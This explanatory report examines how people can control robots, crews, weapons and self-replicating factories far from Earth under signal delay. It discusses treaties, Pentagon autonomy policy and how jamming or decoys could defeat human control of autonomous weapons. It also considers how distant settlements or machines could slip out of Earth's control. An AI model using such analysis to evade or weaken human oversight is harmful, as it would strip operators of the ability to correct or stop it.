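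For work on the Moon, a crew at L1 would save a minute and a half, too little to justify the flight. Being nearby would help more with continuous steering, but the Lunokhod crews and the operators in NASA's later simulations managed to drive with delays of several seconds. At Mars, a job that might take days from Earth would take a nearby crew an afternoon.

The crew would also have little time to drive a rover. Fong and colleagues outline a 21-day flight in NASA's Orion capsule that would spend about 13.5 days over the Moon's far side. Even if the astronauts drove in shifts around the clock at Endurance's top speed of 1 kilometre per hour, the rover would cover at most 324 kilometres, about a sixth of Endurance's planned route.

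ESA's *Orbiting astronaut oversees robot team on Earth* points out that control from orbit would avoid "the cost and risk of landing". The crew would still need a spacecraft that could keep them alive throughout the trip and bring them home. A Mars mission would expose them to radiation and the risk of equipment failure for years. If a mission is already taking people to Mars, operating robots from orbit seems an obvious use of their time. If that is the only reason to send them, it has to be weighed against improving the robots' onboard software, which would put nobody in danger.

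Operating robots also takes attention from the crew's other work. The astronauts who operated K10 had a low workload, but in 2018 DLR found that new functions for Rollin' Justin increased the demands on the person supervising it. A small crew would have to do this while also running and repairing its own spacecraft.

### Crews without quick help

Astronauts on the ISS can ask mission control a question and get an answer at once. At Mars they would wait 6 to 45 minutes. Fong and colleagues expect crews far from Earth to take over jobs that flight controllers do now. Astronauts operating a rover would have to manage its power and temperature, find its faults and deal with emergencies themselves. The K10 astronauts used a single laptop, but these crews would probably need dedicated displays, perhaps several large screens.

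Months or years could pass between an astronaut's training on Earth and the work. Fong and colleagues therefore suggest training crews during the flight, shortly before they need a skill. The astronauts who operated the K10 rover learned this way, but their tasks needed little human intervention, so their success doesn't show that an hour's training would prepare someone to repair a rover.

A crew may also have to sort out a robot's mistakes without advice from Earth. Rollin' Justin's operators relied mainly on live video from the robot's own cameras, and they asked for a wider field of view. *Cosmic Troubleshooting* (Filthaut, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2024) explores whether a view of the robot from outside could help astronauts deal with its errors.

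Software might answer some of the questions crews now ask Earth. Before the last Surface Avatar session, Kim trained with a chatbot that explained the robots and their controls. DLR suggests that such an assistant could help crews at Mars during the long waits for replies from Earth. It would need to be reliable in an emergency, when a crew has little time to check an answer.

### Authority over the crew

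A crew in orbit could handle some events that end before any signal of them reaches Earth. A well-prepared astronaut near Mars could have used the 85 seconds between Schiaparelli's first error and the release of its parachute to respond.

But controllers on Earth could not direct the astronaut any faster than the lander. Suppose a crew at Mars decides to drill in a place that scientists want to protect from contamination. When Mars is farthest away, controllers learn of the decision 22 minutes later, and their order to stop takes another 22 minutes to arrive. If the drilling takes half an hour, it is over before the order arrives. Controllers would therefore have to set limits in advance, as they do for a machine. A person can understand the purpose of a limit and apply it to a case that nobody foresaw, but can also decide to ignore it. The same would be true of a local commander of armed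 systems.

*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers must specify who can approve or cancel a robot's action, and what the robot may do if help comes too late. With a crew nearby, designers would also have to decide whose order counts when the crew and Earth disagree. A late order from Earth may be based on information that the crew knows is out of date, so giving Earth automatic priority could be dangerous.

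### Stations with nobody aboard

A nearby crew can control robots only while it is there. Badger (2018), in *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*, notes that spacecraft and habitats for a Mars expedition would be empty for most of their lives. Her team studied a ship left in orbit while its crew works on the surface. Engineers call this state dormancy, but most of the ship's systems would keep running. The main exception is life support, which isn't needed when no one is aboard.

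The ISS is a poor model for an uncrewed ship at Mars, which would have a slower link and nobody aboard to close a valve. The station's crew takes samples and deals with leaks by hand, while people on the ground do nearly all the data analysis. The station sends down about 180,000 pieces of information a day, not counting experiments, according to Frank's talk in ASU News.

Badger's team uses *time to criticality*, the time between the first sign of a problem and serious harm if nobody intervenes. Suppose a leak would drain a cooling system in 30 minutes. When Mars is nearest, the signal's round trip leaves controllers on Earth about 24 minutes to diagnose the leak and send a command. When Mars is farthest, the system would drain before any reply could arrive. If an automatic valve cuts the leak to a tenth of its original rate, the time to criticality grows to five hours, and controllers on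 Earth have time to help again.

The study recommends onboard software that can assess the whole ship, respond to faults and make new plans. It also suggests comparing the cost of installing sensors and motorised valves throughout the ship with that of a mobile robot that takes measurements and turns manual valves. Some repairs could wait until the crew returns, if mission planners accept the added risk that astronauts may have to board a damaged ship in spacesuits.

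## Weapons beyond Earth orbit

An uncrewed spacecraft at Mars has to handle only its own faults, but a weapon there would also face opponents, who could time an attack to exploit the signal delay or cut the link to Earth. No such weapon is publicly known to exist, so any study of how people would control one has to rely on treaties, military rules and calculations.

### Military plans for cislunar space

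No state has openly placed a weapon beyond Earth orbit. In the late 1950s the US Air Force studied setting off a nuclear bomb on the Moon as a show of strength, then dropped the idea. The Soviet Union fired a cannon from its Salyut 3 space station in 1975, but the station was only a few hundred kilometres up. The space-based missile interceptors that President Trump ordered in January 2025 would also orbit close to Earth.

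The best-known military plans for *cislunar space*, the region between Earth and the Moon, are for surveillance. Oracle, a programme of the US Air Force's research laboratory, would station an unarmed spacecraft with cameras near L1, the balance point on Earth's side of the Moon. The laboratory had been aiming to launch it in about 2027. A sphere that reaches the Moon has about 760 times the volume of one that reaches geostationary orbit, and an object at the Moon looks about 115 times fainter from Earth than it would in geostationary orbit. The absence of known weapons in cislunar space is therefore weaker evidence that none exist than it would be close to Earth.

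American planners increasingly treat space as a place where the country may have to fight. *Space Warfighting*, a framework the US Space Force released in April 2025, includes attacks on orbiting spacecraft among the ways to win control of space. A presidential order of December 2025 called for the ability to detect and counter threats from very low Earth orbit through cislunar space.

The main American rules on autonomy apply in space as they do elsewhere. The newest is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires AI used for national security to be "controllable". People must be able to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". People on Earth could do both within seconds for a weapon near the Moon. At Mars, they would see a weapon's actions 3 to 22 minutes late, and a correction would take just as long to arrive.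 Whether a weapon meets the standard could therefore depend on how quickly an encounter unfolds.

### Article IV and the test ban

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds all the major space powers. Article IV forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around Earth, to install them on celestial bodies, or to "station such weapons in outer space in any other manner". It also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, military manoeuvres and weapons tests on them.

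| Place | Weapons of mass destruction | Conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit around Earth | Ban | No ban |
| Surface of the Moon or Mars | Ban | Peaceful use only, no bases or weapons tests |
| Orbit around the Moon or Mars | Ban | Unclear |
| Open space between the planets | Ban | No ban |

A state could therefore place a satellite armed with conventional missiles halfway to Mars without breaking Article IV. It is unclear whether the article bars such weapons from lunar orbit, because its rule on peaceful purposes refers to the Moon itself. The Moon Agreement of 1979 settles this by extending its rules to lunar orbits, and it prohibits any use of force there. But fewer than 20 states belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China do not.

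Although this gap allows states to have conventional weapons, Article III of the treaty requires them to follow the United Nations Charter in space, so they may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

Closing the gap would be difficult, because the treaty doesn't define a weapon and almost any spacecraft can serve as one by ramming its target. At 2 kilometres per second, each kilogram of a spacecraft carries 2 million joules of kinetic energy, about half the energy released by a kilogram of TNT. An inspector could count missiles, but couldn't tell from a spacecraft's hardware whether its operators would ram something with it.

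The other main limit is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which followed an American test that damaged several satellites. It prohibits any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" in space, so it is also an obstacle to nuclear asteroid missions. France and China never joined. The United States interprets the treaty as not restricting the use of nuclear weapons in war. A broader ban from 1996 has still not come into force.

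Both treaties depend largely on states keeping their word. A government can leave the Outer Space Treaty with one year's notice and the test ban with three months' notice. The Outer Space Treaty provides for visits to stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not inspections of spacecraft in open space. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. American officials had accused Russia of developing such a weapon, which Russia denied.

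### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and replaced by a new version in 2023. Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase does not specify when a person must exercise that judgment, so a decision made days before a shot might satisfy the requirement.

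The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although it may track them, time its shot and steer itself to them. DART would have been in this category if it had been a weapon. An *autonomous* weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. It counts as *operator-supervised* if people can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely mix up these terms.

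| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to the limits | It stops or asks an operator | It stops or asks an operator |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No specific rule |
| Supervised weapons exempt from senior review | Only in defence of crewed sites and platforms | Also in defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |

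The 2012 rule on lost communications let a weapon finish a task that a person had approved, but not choose a new target. Removing the rule probably loosened the policy less than it appears to. A weapon that starts choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, and under the 2023 text most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The 2012 version also required senior review of autonomous weapons unless they were exempt. But designers no longer have a clear instruction, and the outcome now depends more on what the reviewers accept.

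*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) highlights the new geographic limit. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". In space, the limit would have to be defined as a volume that moves with an orbit instead of an area on a map.

The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles could matter more near the Moon. It is unclear from the directive whether a satellite counts as a vehicle. If it does, an armed escort for a satellite could skip senior review as long as its targets were objects rather than people. Scharre points out that weapons defending crewed sites may respond only to sudden or massed attacks, and that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles has no such condition.

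NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, requires the Pentagon to produce a third version of the directive within 90 days and to review the text every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked for safeguards if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement. In July a Senate panel approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have been public by early December.

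### The UN talks of November 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Instead, a group of government experts has two years to draft an "instrument". States will decide whether it should be binding only after the drafting ends.

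The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject three weeks before the conference ended. Under the consensus rule, that majority could not overcome the objections of a few military powers.

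The experts' working draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". For a weapon far from Earth, a government could claim that a long signal delay is part of the context and justifies less human involvement. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asks for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. Under that wording, a delay too long for human control might be a reason not to deploy the weapon.

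### One encounter at three distances

Suppose an uncrewed weapon detects an unknown object 1,000 kilometres away, closing at 2 kilometres per second. The object will arrive in 500 seconds. The weapon carries an interceptor that flies at 1 kilometre per second and must hit the object while it is still at least 100 kilometres away. The object reaches that distance after 450 seconds, and the interceptor takes 100 seconds to fly there, so the weapon must launch it within 350 seconds of detection. An order can still divert the interceptor until impact.

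Let R be the round-trip time and D the time people on Earth take to decide, both in seconds. They can approve the launch if

R + D ≤ 350

If the weapon launches without waiting, they can veto the strike if

R + D ≤ 450

| Weapon's location | Earliest reply after detection | Reply after a three-minute decision | What people on Earth can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the Moon | 2.6 s | 3 min 3 s | Approve |
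| One light-minute away | 2 min | 5 min | Approve, with 50 s to spare |
| Mars, nearest | 6 min 12 s | 9 min 12 s | Veto, if they decide within 78 s |
| Mars, farthest | 44 min 35 s | 47 min 35 s | Neither |

When Mars is farthest away, the report of the object reaches Earth almost 14 minutes after the encounter ends. Even when Mars is nearest, Earth cannot approve a launch in time, because the fastest possible reply arrives 22 seconds after the launch deadline. A veto is possible only when Mars is within about 67 million kilometres, which happens for short periods in some years and not at all in others.

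As with a nuclear device at an asteroid, a lost approval would prevent the strike, but a lost veto would let it go ahead.

Even with time to reply, people may not see an object clearly enough to make a good decision. With a camera like DART's, a spacecraft five metres wide would fill about one pixel at 1,000 kilometres. For the weapon near the Moon, the last picture that could still affect the launch would be taken from 305 kilometres away, and the object would be three or four pixels wide. People would have to rely more on the object's path, its radio signals and what they already knew about who was flying nearby.

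The limits depend as much on the sensor as on the distance from Earth. To leave time for a three-minute decision, the weapon has to detect the object at a distance of at least

2 km/s × (R + 180 s + 150 s)

The last term covers the 150 seconds between the launch deadline and the object's arrival. The result is about 1,400 kilometres for Mars at its nearest and about 6,000 at its farthest. A telescope with six times the range would therefore make human approval possible in every row of the table, provided the object was bright and large enough to see. A faster object leaves less time for human decisions. At DART's impact speed of 6.1 kilometres per second, people one light-minute away could no longer approve the launch but would have 26 seconds to veto the strike.

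Distance can also change a weapon's category under the Pentagon's directive. Near the Moon, a weapon could count as operator-supervised, because people can stop an attack in time. When Mars is farthest from Earth, nobody on Earth could stop an attack there in time, so the same weapon would lose any exemption from senior review that depends on supervision. The directive's other safeguard, getting an operator's input when something goes wrong, would also take too long in a fast encounter there, so the weapon would have to stop the attack instead.

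### Encounters that last for days

Many encounters in space are much slower. An object that approaches at 10 metres per second from 10,000 kilometres away takes about 11.5 days to arrive. Even with Mars at its farthest from Earth, that is enough time for more than 370 round-trip signals between the two planets. People could ask the owner what the object is doing, move the weapon out of the way, or meet to discuss a response. Perseverance took almost seven months to fly to Mars, so an attack launched from Earth on a similar path would give its target months to respond if anyone was tracking it.

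However, a slow encounter can end quickly. If a foreign spacecraft drifts closer for a week and then fires a projectile at 2 kilometres per second from 50 kilometres away, the target has 25 seconds to respond. A controller on Earth could just about respond in that time if the target were near the Moon, but not if it were one light-minute away. Controllers can use the days of approach to decide what the target's weapon should treat as an attack, but they may not have time to judge the attack itself.

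Governments could also insist that foreign spacecraft keep their distance. A spacecraft would have to stay at least 240 kilometres from a target one light-minute from Earth, and more than 5,300 kilometres from one at Mars's farthest distance, for a reply from Earth to reach the target before such a projectile did. But the Outer Space Treaty gives every state free access to space and lets none claim any part of it, so a government could ask others to respect such a zone but could not treat it as its territory.

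### When the weapon loses contact

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact with Earth. It could hold fire, finish a task that people have approved, or choose its own targets. An opponent who knows which response was chosen can trigger it when it suits them by *jamming* the radio link, which means drowning it out with noise.

If the weapon holds fire when it loses contact, an attacker can disable it by jamming the link. In the encounter above, the attacker would need to block the link for only a few minutes. Holding fire still seems the best default where failing to shoot would do little harm, such as for a weapon that guards an uncrewed relay satellite. It is harder to justify for a weapon that protects a crew.

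If a weapon continues its approved task after losing contact, jamming can't stop the attack, but it can stop controllers from calling it off. Suppose controllers approve a strike on a ship and then agree to a ceasefire. Anyone who wants the war to continue can jam the order to cancel. Designers could limit this danger by making each approval expire after an hour, but an opponent could then disarm the weapon by blocking the renewal.

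A weapon that selects its own targets keeps working when the link to its operators is jammed, so an opponent has to deceive it instead. The opponent could release decoys, or jam the link while a neutral spacecraft passes close by and hope that the weapon attacks it. Jamming would then cut off the operators, the only people who might have noticed the trick. Designers could reduce this risk by letting the weapon act alone only against objects that it measures to be on a collision course with it. An opponent might still find a way to put a neutral spacecraft on such a course.

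The Pentagon's 2012 directive barred the semi-autonomous weapons it covered from choosing new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version lists jamming, decoys and false signals among the possible causes of failure and requires tests against opponents who adapt. But it adds that reducing the risk of failure does not mean "never engaging targets", so holding fire is not its general default.

Jamming becomes easier with distance from Earth because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel. A jammer 1,000 kilometres from a weapon at Mars is at least 55,700 times closer to it than Earth is. With similar antennas, the jammer could match the strength of Earth's signal with about one three-billionth of the power. If the weapon's dish points at Earth, it picks up much less from other directions, but even if this weakened the jammer's signal 100,000 times, the jammer would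 need only about 1/31,000 of Earth's power. Near the Moon, a jammer at the same distance from a weapon would need about 1/150,000 of Earth's power before any such weakening.

The weapon may also be unable to distinguish a loss of signal caused by an attack from an ordinary one. Its designers can give it separate instructions for the two-week silence at solar conjunction, but opponents can also look up when it will occur and could attack then without jamming anything.

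### Whether approval in advance counts as control

People on Earth could usually control a fast encounter at Mars only by authorising action in advance. Governments and campaigners disagree about whether this counts as human control.

Those who accept advance approval of an attack can point out that this already happens with homing missiles. Someone who fires one at a ship has chosen the target, even if the missile guides itself for the last few kilometres. The Pentagon's directive treats semi-autonomous weapons this way. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the experts' references to control should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

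Critics answer that many authorisations don't identify a target. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the weapons-law campaign group Article 36, discusses weapons that compare sensor readings with a general "target profile". Their user may not know what the weapon will strike, when or where. The group also wants to exclude weapons that need only nominal human input, such as a button pressed out of habit. Human Rights Watch objects that the experts deleted a requirement for a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable" to the people responsible for it.

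How much an authorisation is worth depends on what can change before the weapon acts. A spacecraft that accelerates at a can move away from its predicted position by up to

½ · a · T²

in a time T. If a is 0.01 metres per second squared, that is 9 kilometres in the 22 minutes a signal takes to reach Mars at its farthest. After a day, it is more than 37,000 kilometres. An approval that made sense for one object in one place may by then apply to empty space or to a different spacecraft.

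Other changes can't be predicted from physics, such as the target's crew surrendering or civilians coming aboard. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a similar duty. A person at Mars could cancel an attack up to the last moment, but a person on Earth would have to rely on the weapon's software to recognise a surrender, which is much harder than recognising the edge of an asteroid.

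Advance approval therefore seems to count as control when it names a particular target, sets narrow limits of time and place, and expires before the facts behind it are likely to change. An order to attack anything that enters a region during the next year is more like laying a mine, because the person who gives it controls the policy but not the individual attacks. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force", and such an order would be hard to reconcile with that.

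### Torres and Deudney on armed settlements

In *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that if Earth can't control a single weapon in time, it may also struggle to control a settlement that has many. Torres expects settlements to grow apart in culture, politics and eventually biology, until each finds it hard to judge what the others intend. They would also have weapons that could destroy one another. People on Earth rely on governments to keep the peace, but Torres argues that no authority could police settlements spread over vast distances. Each settlement would then have reason to strike first out of fear, so Torres concludes that humanity should delay colonising space.

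Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, reaches a similar conclusion in *Dark Skies* (2020), with more attention to the solar system. He expects distant settlements to seek independence and become rivals of Earth. A settlement that could push asteroids away from Earth, or move them for mining, could also push one towards Earth. Deudney wants people to give up colonisation for the foreseeable future and concentrate on arms control and on using space to protect Earth.

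The encounter at Mars supports part of their case. A government on Earth could not approve the shots in a fast battle there, so it would have to let local commanders or machines decide when to fire. If the commanders sided with the settlement, or the settlers took over the machines, Earth would learn of it minutes later, but any force it sent would take months to arrive.

Milan Ćirković replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) that Torres's picture of inevitable fear and war is unconvincing. He thinks it is more dangerous to take such arguments too seriously, because humanity could then delay or lose a flourishing future in space.

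Defenders also benefit because warnings travel much faster than spacecraft. A warning from Mars reaches Earth in at most 22 minutes, while an attack on the path Perseverance took would need almost seven months. A settlement that can see an attack coming has less reason to strike first. This advantage shrinks between stars. A ship travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light from the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, would arrive less than six months after the light from its departure. Torres's argument is therefore much stronger for other stars than for Mars.

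History also suggests that governments can keep their authority over distant places despite slow communication. European governments ruled distant colonies for centuries through governors, garrisons and control of trade. News crossed the Atlantic so slowly that British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their governments had signed a peace treaty in Europe. A settlement on Mars that needed spare parts and medicine from Earth would have a strong reason to obey, whatever the signal delay. Earth's control would weaken as the settlement learned to supply itself, and many European colonies broke away.

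Deudney's diverted asteroid remains a serious danger even within the solar system, but signal delay adds little to the danger because the asteroid could take years to arrive. Earth's safety would depend on someone noticing the change of course early enough to deflect the asteroid again.

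## Mines and factories far from Earth

AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids for metal, plans to launch a mission called Autonomy-1 in early 2027. The spacecraft is meant to operate from its separation from the rocket to the end of the mission "without a single command from the ground", according to Wall (2026) in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*.

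Unlike a weapon, which may have to make one decision in a few minutes, the control software in a mine or factory would make small decisions for years with few people watching. It could repeat a mistake many times before anyone noticed.

### What Autonomy-1 would decide

A program called Solo would run the spacecraft, according to Футуро's *Компанія з видобутку копалин на астероїдах*, a Ukrainian translation of Wall's article. Solo would coordinate the craft's functions, make decisions during the flight and operate the scientific instruments, including a NASA light sensor for research on the Sun. The craft would send data to Earth so that engineers could follow its decisions, but the engineers would send nothing back. The article does not list the decisions Solo may make or the limits on them.

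Solo sits on top of AstroForge's older flight software, which is deterministic, so the same measurements always produce the same response. The older software would act as a built-in limit if it can refuse Solo's instructions, but the article does not state whether it can. Advanced Space has tested a clearer example of such a limit on CAPSTONE, a small spacecraft orbiting the Moon. An onboard neural network designed a manoeuvre, and a separate safety check then tested the result. An earlier attempt had ended in a software failure, but it showed that the error handling worked.

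AstroForge's chief executive, Matt Gialich, says the company does not intend to send any commands to its Autonomy-1 spacecraft. The craft should still have a receiver of some kind, because international radio rules require spacecraft to carry a device that silences their transmitters on command. Engineers could let the receiver accept an order to stop other activities too. They would also need it for collision warnings, because satellite operators in Earth orbit rely on tracking from the ground to learn that something may hit their satellites.

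AstroForge wants to mine with many spacecraft at once, and steering each by hand would be difficult and expensive. Signal delay does not explain the autonomous design, since a round trip to Earth orbit takes a fraction of a second.

The claim to be first needs qualifying, because Sputnik 1 could not receive commands in 1957 either, though it had almost nothing to decide. An uneventful flight by Autonomy-1 would also prove little, since a stored command sequence might complete it just as well. Solo would show its worth if something broke and it responded well.

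AstroForge plans to try Solo first on DeepSpace-2, a probe that will travel to a near-Earth asteroid. Solo will run in "shadow mode", making decisions that the probe does not carry out, so engineers can compare them with people's decisions. But DeepSpace-2 is due to launch with the IM-3 lunar lander, which has slipped to early 2027. AstroForge's home page lists both late 2026 and 2027. Autonomy-1 is due to launch at about the same time, on the first orbital flight of a new rocket, so engineers may have little time to learn from the shadow test before then.

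Spider's Web's *Początek nowej ery na orbicie. Zrezygnują z ludzi i zarobią wielkie pieniądze* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that it had solved nearly every constraint except dependence on Earth, and had now found a solution to that too. The company's record is much weaker than this suggests. Its first spacecraft, Brokkr-1, reached orbit in 2023 but never managed to test its refining equipment. Its second was Odin.

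### How AstroForge lost Odin

AstroForge's Odin spacecraft left Earth on 26 February 2025 to fly past an asteroid that might be rich in metal. The company had built it in less than ten months for about $3.5 million and gave it a 30 per cent chance of success, according to Snowden in *Odin't*, the company's own account.

The trouble began on the ground, where the main antenna station, in Australia, had technical problems. Another station had the wrong pointing coordinates, and a third had lost an amplifier the day before launch. According to a company update quoted by IFLScience, an antenna also had the wrong polarisation (the orientation of its radio waves), which blocked commands and data for about the first four hours. If the solar panels had failed to open, Odin's battery would have lasted only about 2.5 hours and run down before the first command could get through. The signal delay was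 trivial by comparison. The company did make contact at about 200,000 kilometres, where a round trip takes 1.3 seconds.

About seven hours into the flight, a radio amateur in Germany picked up Odin's faint signal with a 22-metre dish. Someone detected a second signal eight hours later. The engineers concluded that Odin's computer had started and responded to commands, and that its panels had produced at least some power. They never regained contact, and AstroForge acknowledged on 6 March that the mission was over, according to The Space Review. Nobody has established the cause, but the panels may not have locked open, or the craft may have been tumbling slowly.

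Better onboard software might have helped a little. The engineers knew before launch that the transmitter's power amplifier would not switch on by itself, and a simple rule could have switched it on without a command. The company now wants its spacecraft to transmit a beacon automatically when they start up. But tests had also suggested a problem with the solar panels, and Solo could not have repaired them if they had jammed.

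### Which lunar jobs people could steer

*Mining beyond Earth with Space Robots* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) divides space mining into six stages: surveying from a distance, prospecting on the ground, taking small samples, large-scale digging, refining, and construction or transport. Lunar and Martian rovers have so far worked only on the early stages. Driverless vehicles are already well established in mines on Earth, but mechanics can't reach the Moon at short notice, so Li and colleagues want machines that can recover from faults themselves.

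They also give signal delay as a reason for autonomy. On the Moon, how much the delay matters depends on the job.

| Job | What can change within seconds | Onboard control | Decisions people on Earth could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospecting | Very little | Stopping at hazards | Each site and sample |
| Digging | Force on the bucket | Force limits | Where to dig and how deep |
| Hauling | Wheel slip, obstacles | Emergency stop | Steering, if the vehicle is slow |
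| Refining | Temperature, pressure | Valves and heaters | Settings, when to start a batch |
| Power | Short circuits | Circuit breakers | Who loses power first, when to reconnect |
| Assembly | Contact between parts | Limits on force and speed | Each movement, checks of each joint |

If an excavator on the Moon hits a buried rock while its bucket is moving at 5 centimetres per second, a stop command from Earth arrives 2.6 seconds later, even if the operator reacts instantly. Until then, the excavator keeps driving the bucket against the rock, for what would otherwise be another 13 centimetres of travel. A 350-kilogram excavator weighs as much on the Moon as 58 kilograms does on Earth, so its wheels could easily slip. It therefore needs an onboard force limit, though people can still choose every trench.

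Digging is also hard to program in advance because lunar soil varies from place to place, and engineers know it from only a few missions. *Learning Tool-Aware Adaptive Compliant Control for Autonomous Regolith Excavation* (2025) describes training a digging program in simulation on many terrains and with many tools. The aim is a machine that adapts to an unfamiliar bucket or patch of soil with little supervision. This training can't prepare the machine for behaviour that the simulation leaves out, as with Schiaparelli's parachute.

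Engineers are still trying to let people control assembly robots by hand. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (2026) describes a mobile robot with an arm in an indoor test area, which has 77 square metres of basalt and lighting like that of the lunar south pole. The planned task is to fetch tools and attach a frame to a mock lander. The operator watches live video and uses a hand controller that can convey forces. In a two-minute drive, the delay grew as the robot moved away from its wireless access point, and sometimes jumped. A lunar site could have the same problem on top of the 2.6-second round-trip delay between Earth and the Moon. If jumps raised the total to 4 seconds, an operator would have to correct 9 per cent of the visible offset each second, instead of 14 per cent, to avoid overshooting.

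Other early jobs would need only one machine. LunaGrid-Lite, a power demonstration by the company Astrobotic, would use a small rover to lay 500 metres of cable on the Moon, then send 1 kilowatt through it. People on Earth could steer a rover that far, since the Lunokhod crews drove theirs many times that distance. Astrobotic's *LunaGrid-Lite Completes Critical Design Review, Flight Model Underway* (2025) gave the second quarter of 2026 as the target for flight readiness.

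Larger plans would need far more operators. Keeping one robot under direct control around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. Sixty robots would need about 250 people, and 100,000 robots would need about 420,000. As with CADRE's lunar rovers, wages are a stronger reason for autonomy than the signal delay.

A robot recently assembled part of an antenna in orbit without direct human control (Howell, *A robot just built a structure autonomously in space*, 2026). SpaceX's plans go much further. In August 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors about plans to build satellite factories on the Moon (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). Robots would go first to build the factories, and people would follow (台灣產經新聞網, *馬斯克構想派遣機器人登月建造工廠*, 2026). Musk admitted that the idea sounds crazy. SpaceX had not published a schedule,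 a budget or a mission design, so it was too early to judge how much control people would keep.

### Factories that build more of themselves

A factory that makes its own machinery could grow without needing every part launched from Earth. A 1980 NASA summer study concluded that such factories were possible in theory and outlined a 100-tonne design. The design included 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots and 4 tonnes of robots for assembly and repair.

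*Closure* is the share of a new factory that an existing one can make from local materials. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) notes that at 80 per cent closure, a fifth of each new factory's mass must still come from Earth. Ten doublings would turn 100 tonnes of machinery into 102,400, and Earth would have to supply about 20,500 tonnes of the increase. Each tonne landed near the lunar poles requires about 4 tonnes in low Earth orbit, so the total launched would be over 80,000 tonnes.

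In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) propose starting smaller. People would land about 12 tonnes of equipment over roughly 20 years. The first machines would build cruder ones, and each later generation would make better materials and more complex parts. In one version of their model, the industry ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In another, with faster manufacturing and 41 tonnes sent from Earth, it reaches 40,000 tonnes and as many as 100,000 robots. They call the assessment very rough, and it leaves out the costs of developing the technology and operating the robots from Earth.

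Their plan changes the role of people step by step.

| Generation | Control | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Teleoperation | From Earth |
| 3 | Teleoperation, with trials of autonomy | Chips from Earth, simple parts made locally |
| 4 | Close supervision, some teleoperation | Machines for making chips under construction |
| 5 | Loose supervision | Chips made locally |
| 6 | Nearly full autonomy | Everything made locally |

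While the industry depends on chips from Earth, people can limit its growth without relying on software, by stopping the shipments. Metzger and colleagues would give up this control for a good reason, since even tiny chips become too expensive to launch in the quantities needed. But their plan also loosens supervision in the same generation that starts making chips. It would be safer to keep importing at least one essential part until people had watched the more autonomous machines for some time.

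*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a factory that would involve more people. It would make simple parts and get most of its complicated machinery from Earth. People would probably run a lunar version from many computers on Earth, while astronauts would operate versions on Mars, Mercury or in the asteroid belt. The team would grow with the factory, which would slow expansion but keep the number of machines per person from rising without limit.

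Ono and colleagues argue that the number of possible states of an adaptable spacecraft soon exceeds what people on the ground can manage. A growing factory would have this problem even without a signal delay.

### How a fault multiplies

Suppose a factory has N machines and doubles their number every D days. An error enters the shared design file, and every machine made from then on has a hidden weakness but otherwise works normally. If L days pass before production stops, the number of faulty machines is

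F = N · (2^(L/D) − 1)

L is the *detection time* plus the time needed to decide on a response and deliver the order. For a factory with 1,000 machines and a doubling time of 180 days, the results are:

| Time before production stops | Faulty machines |
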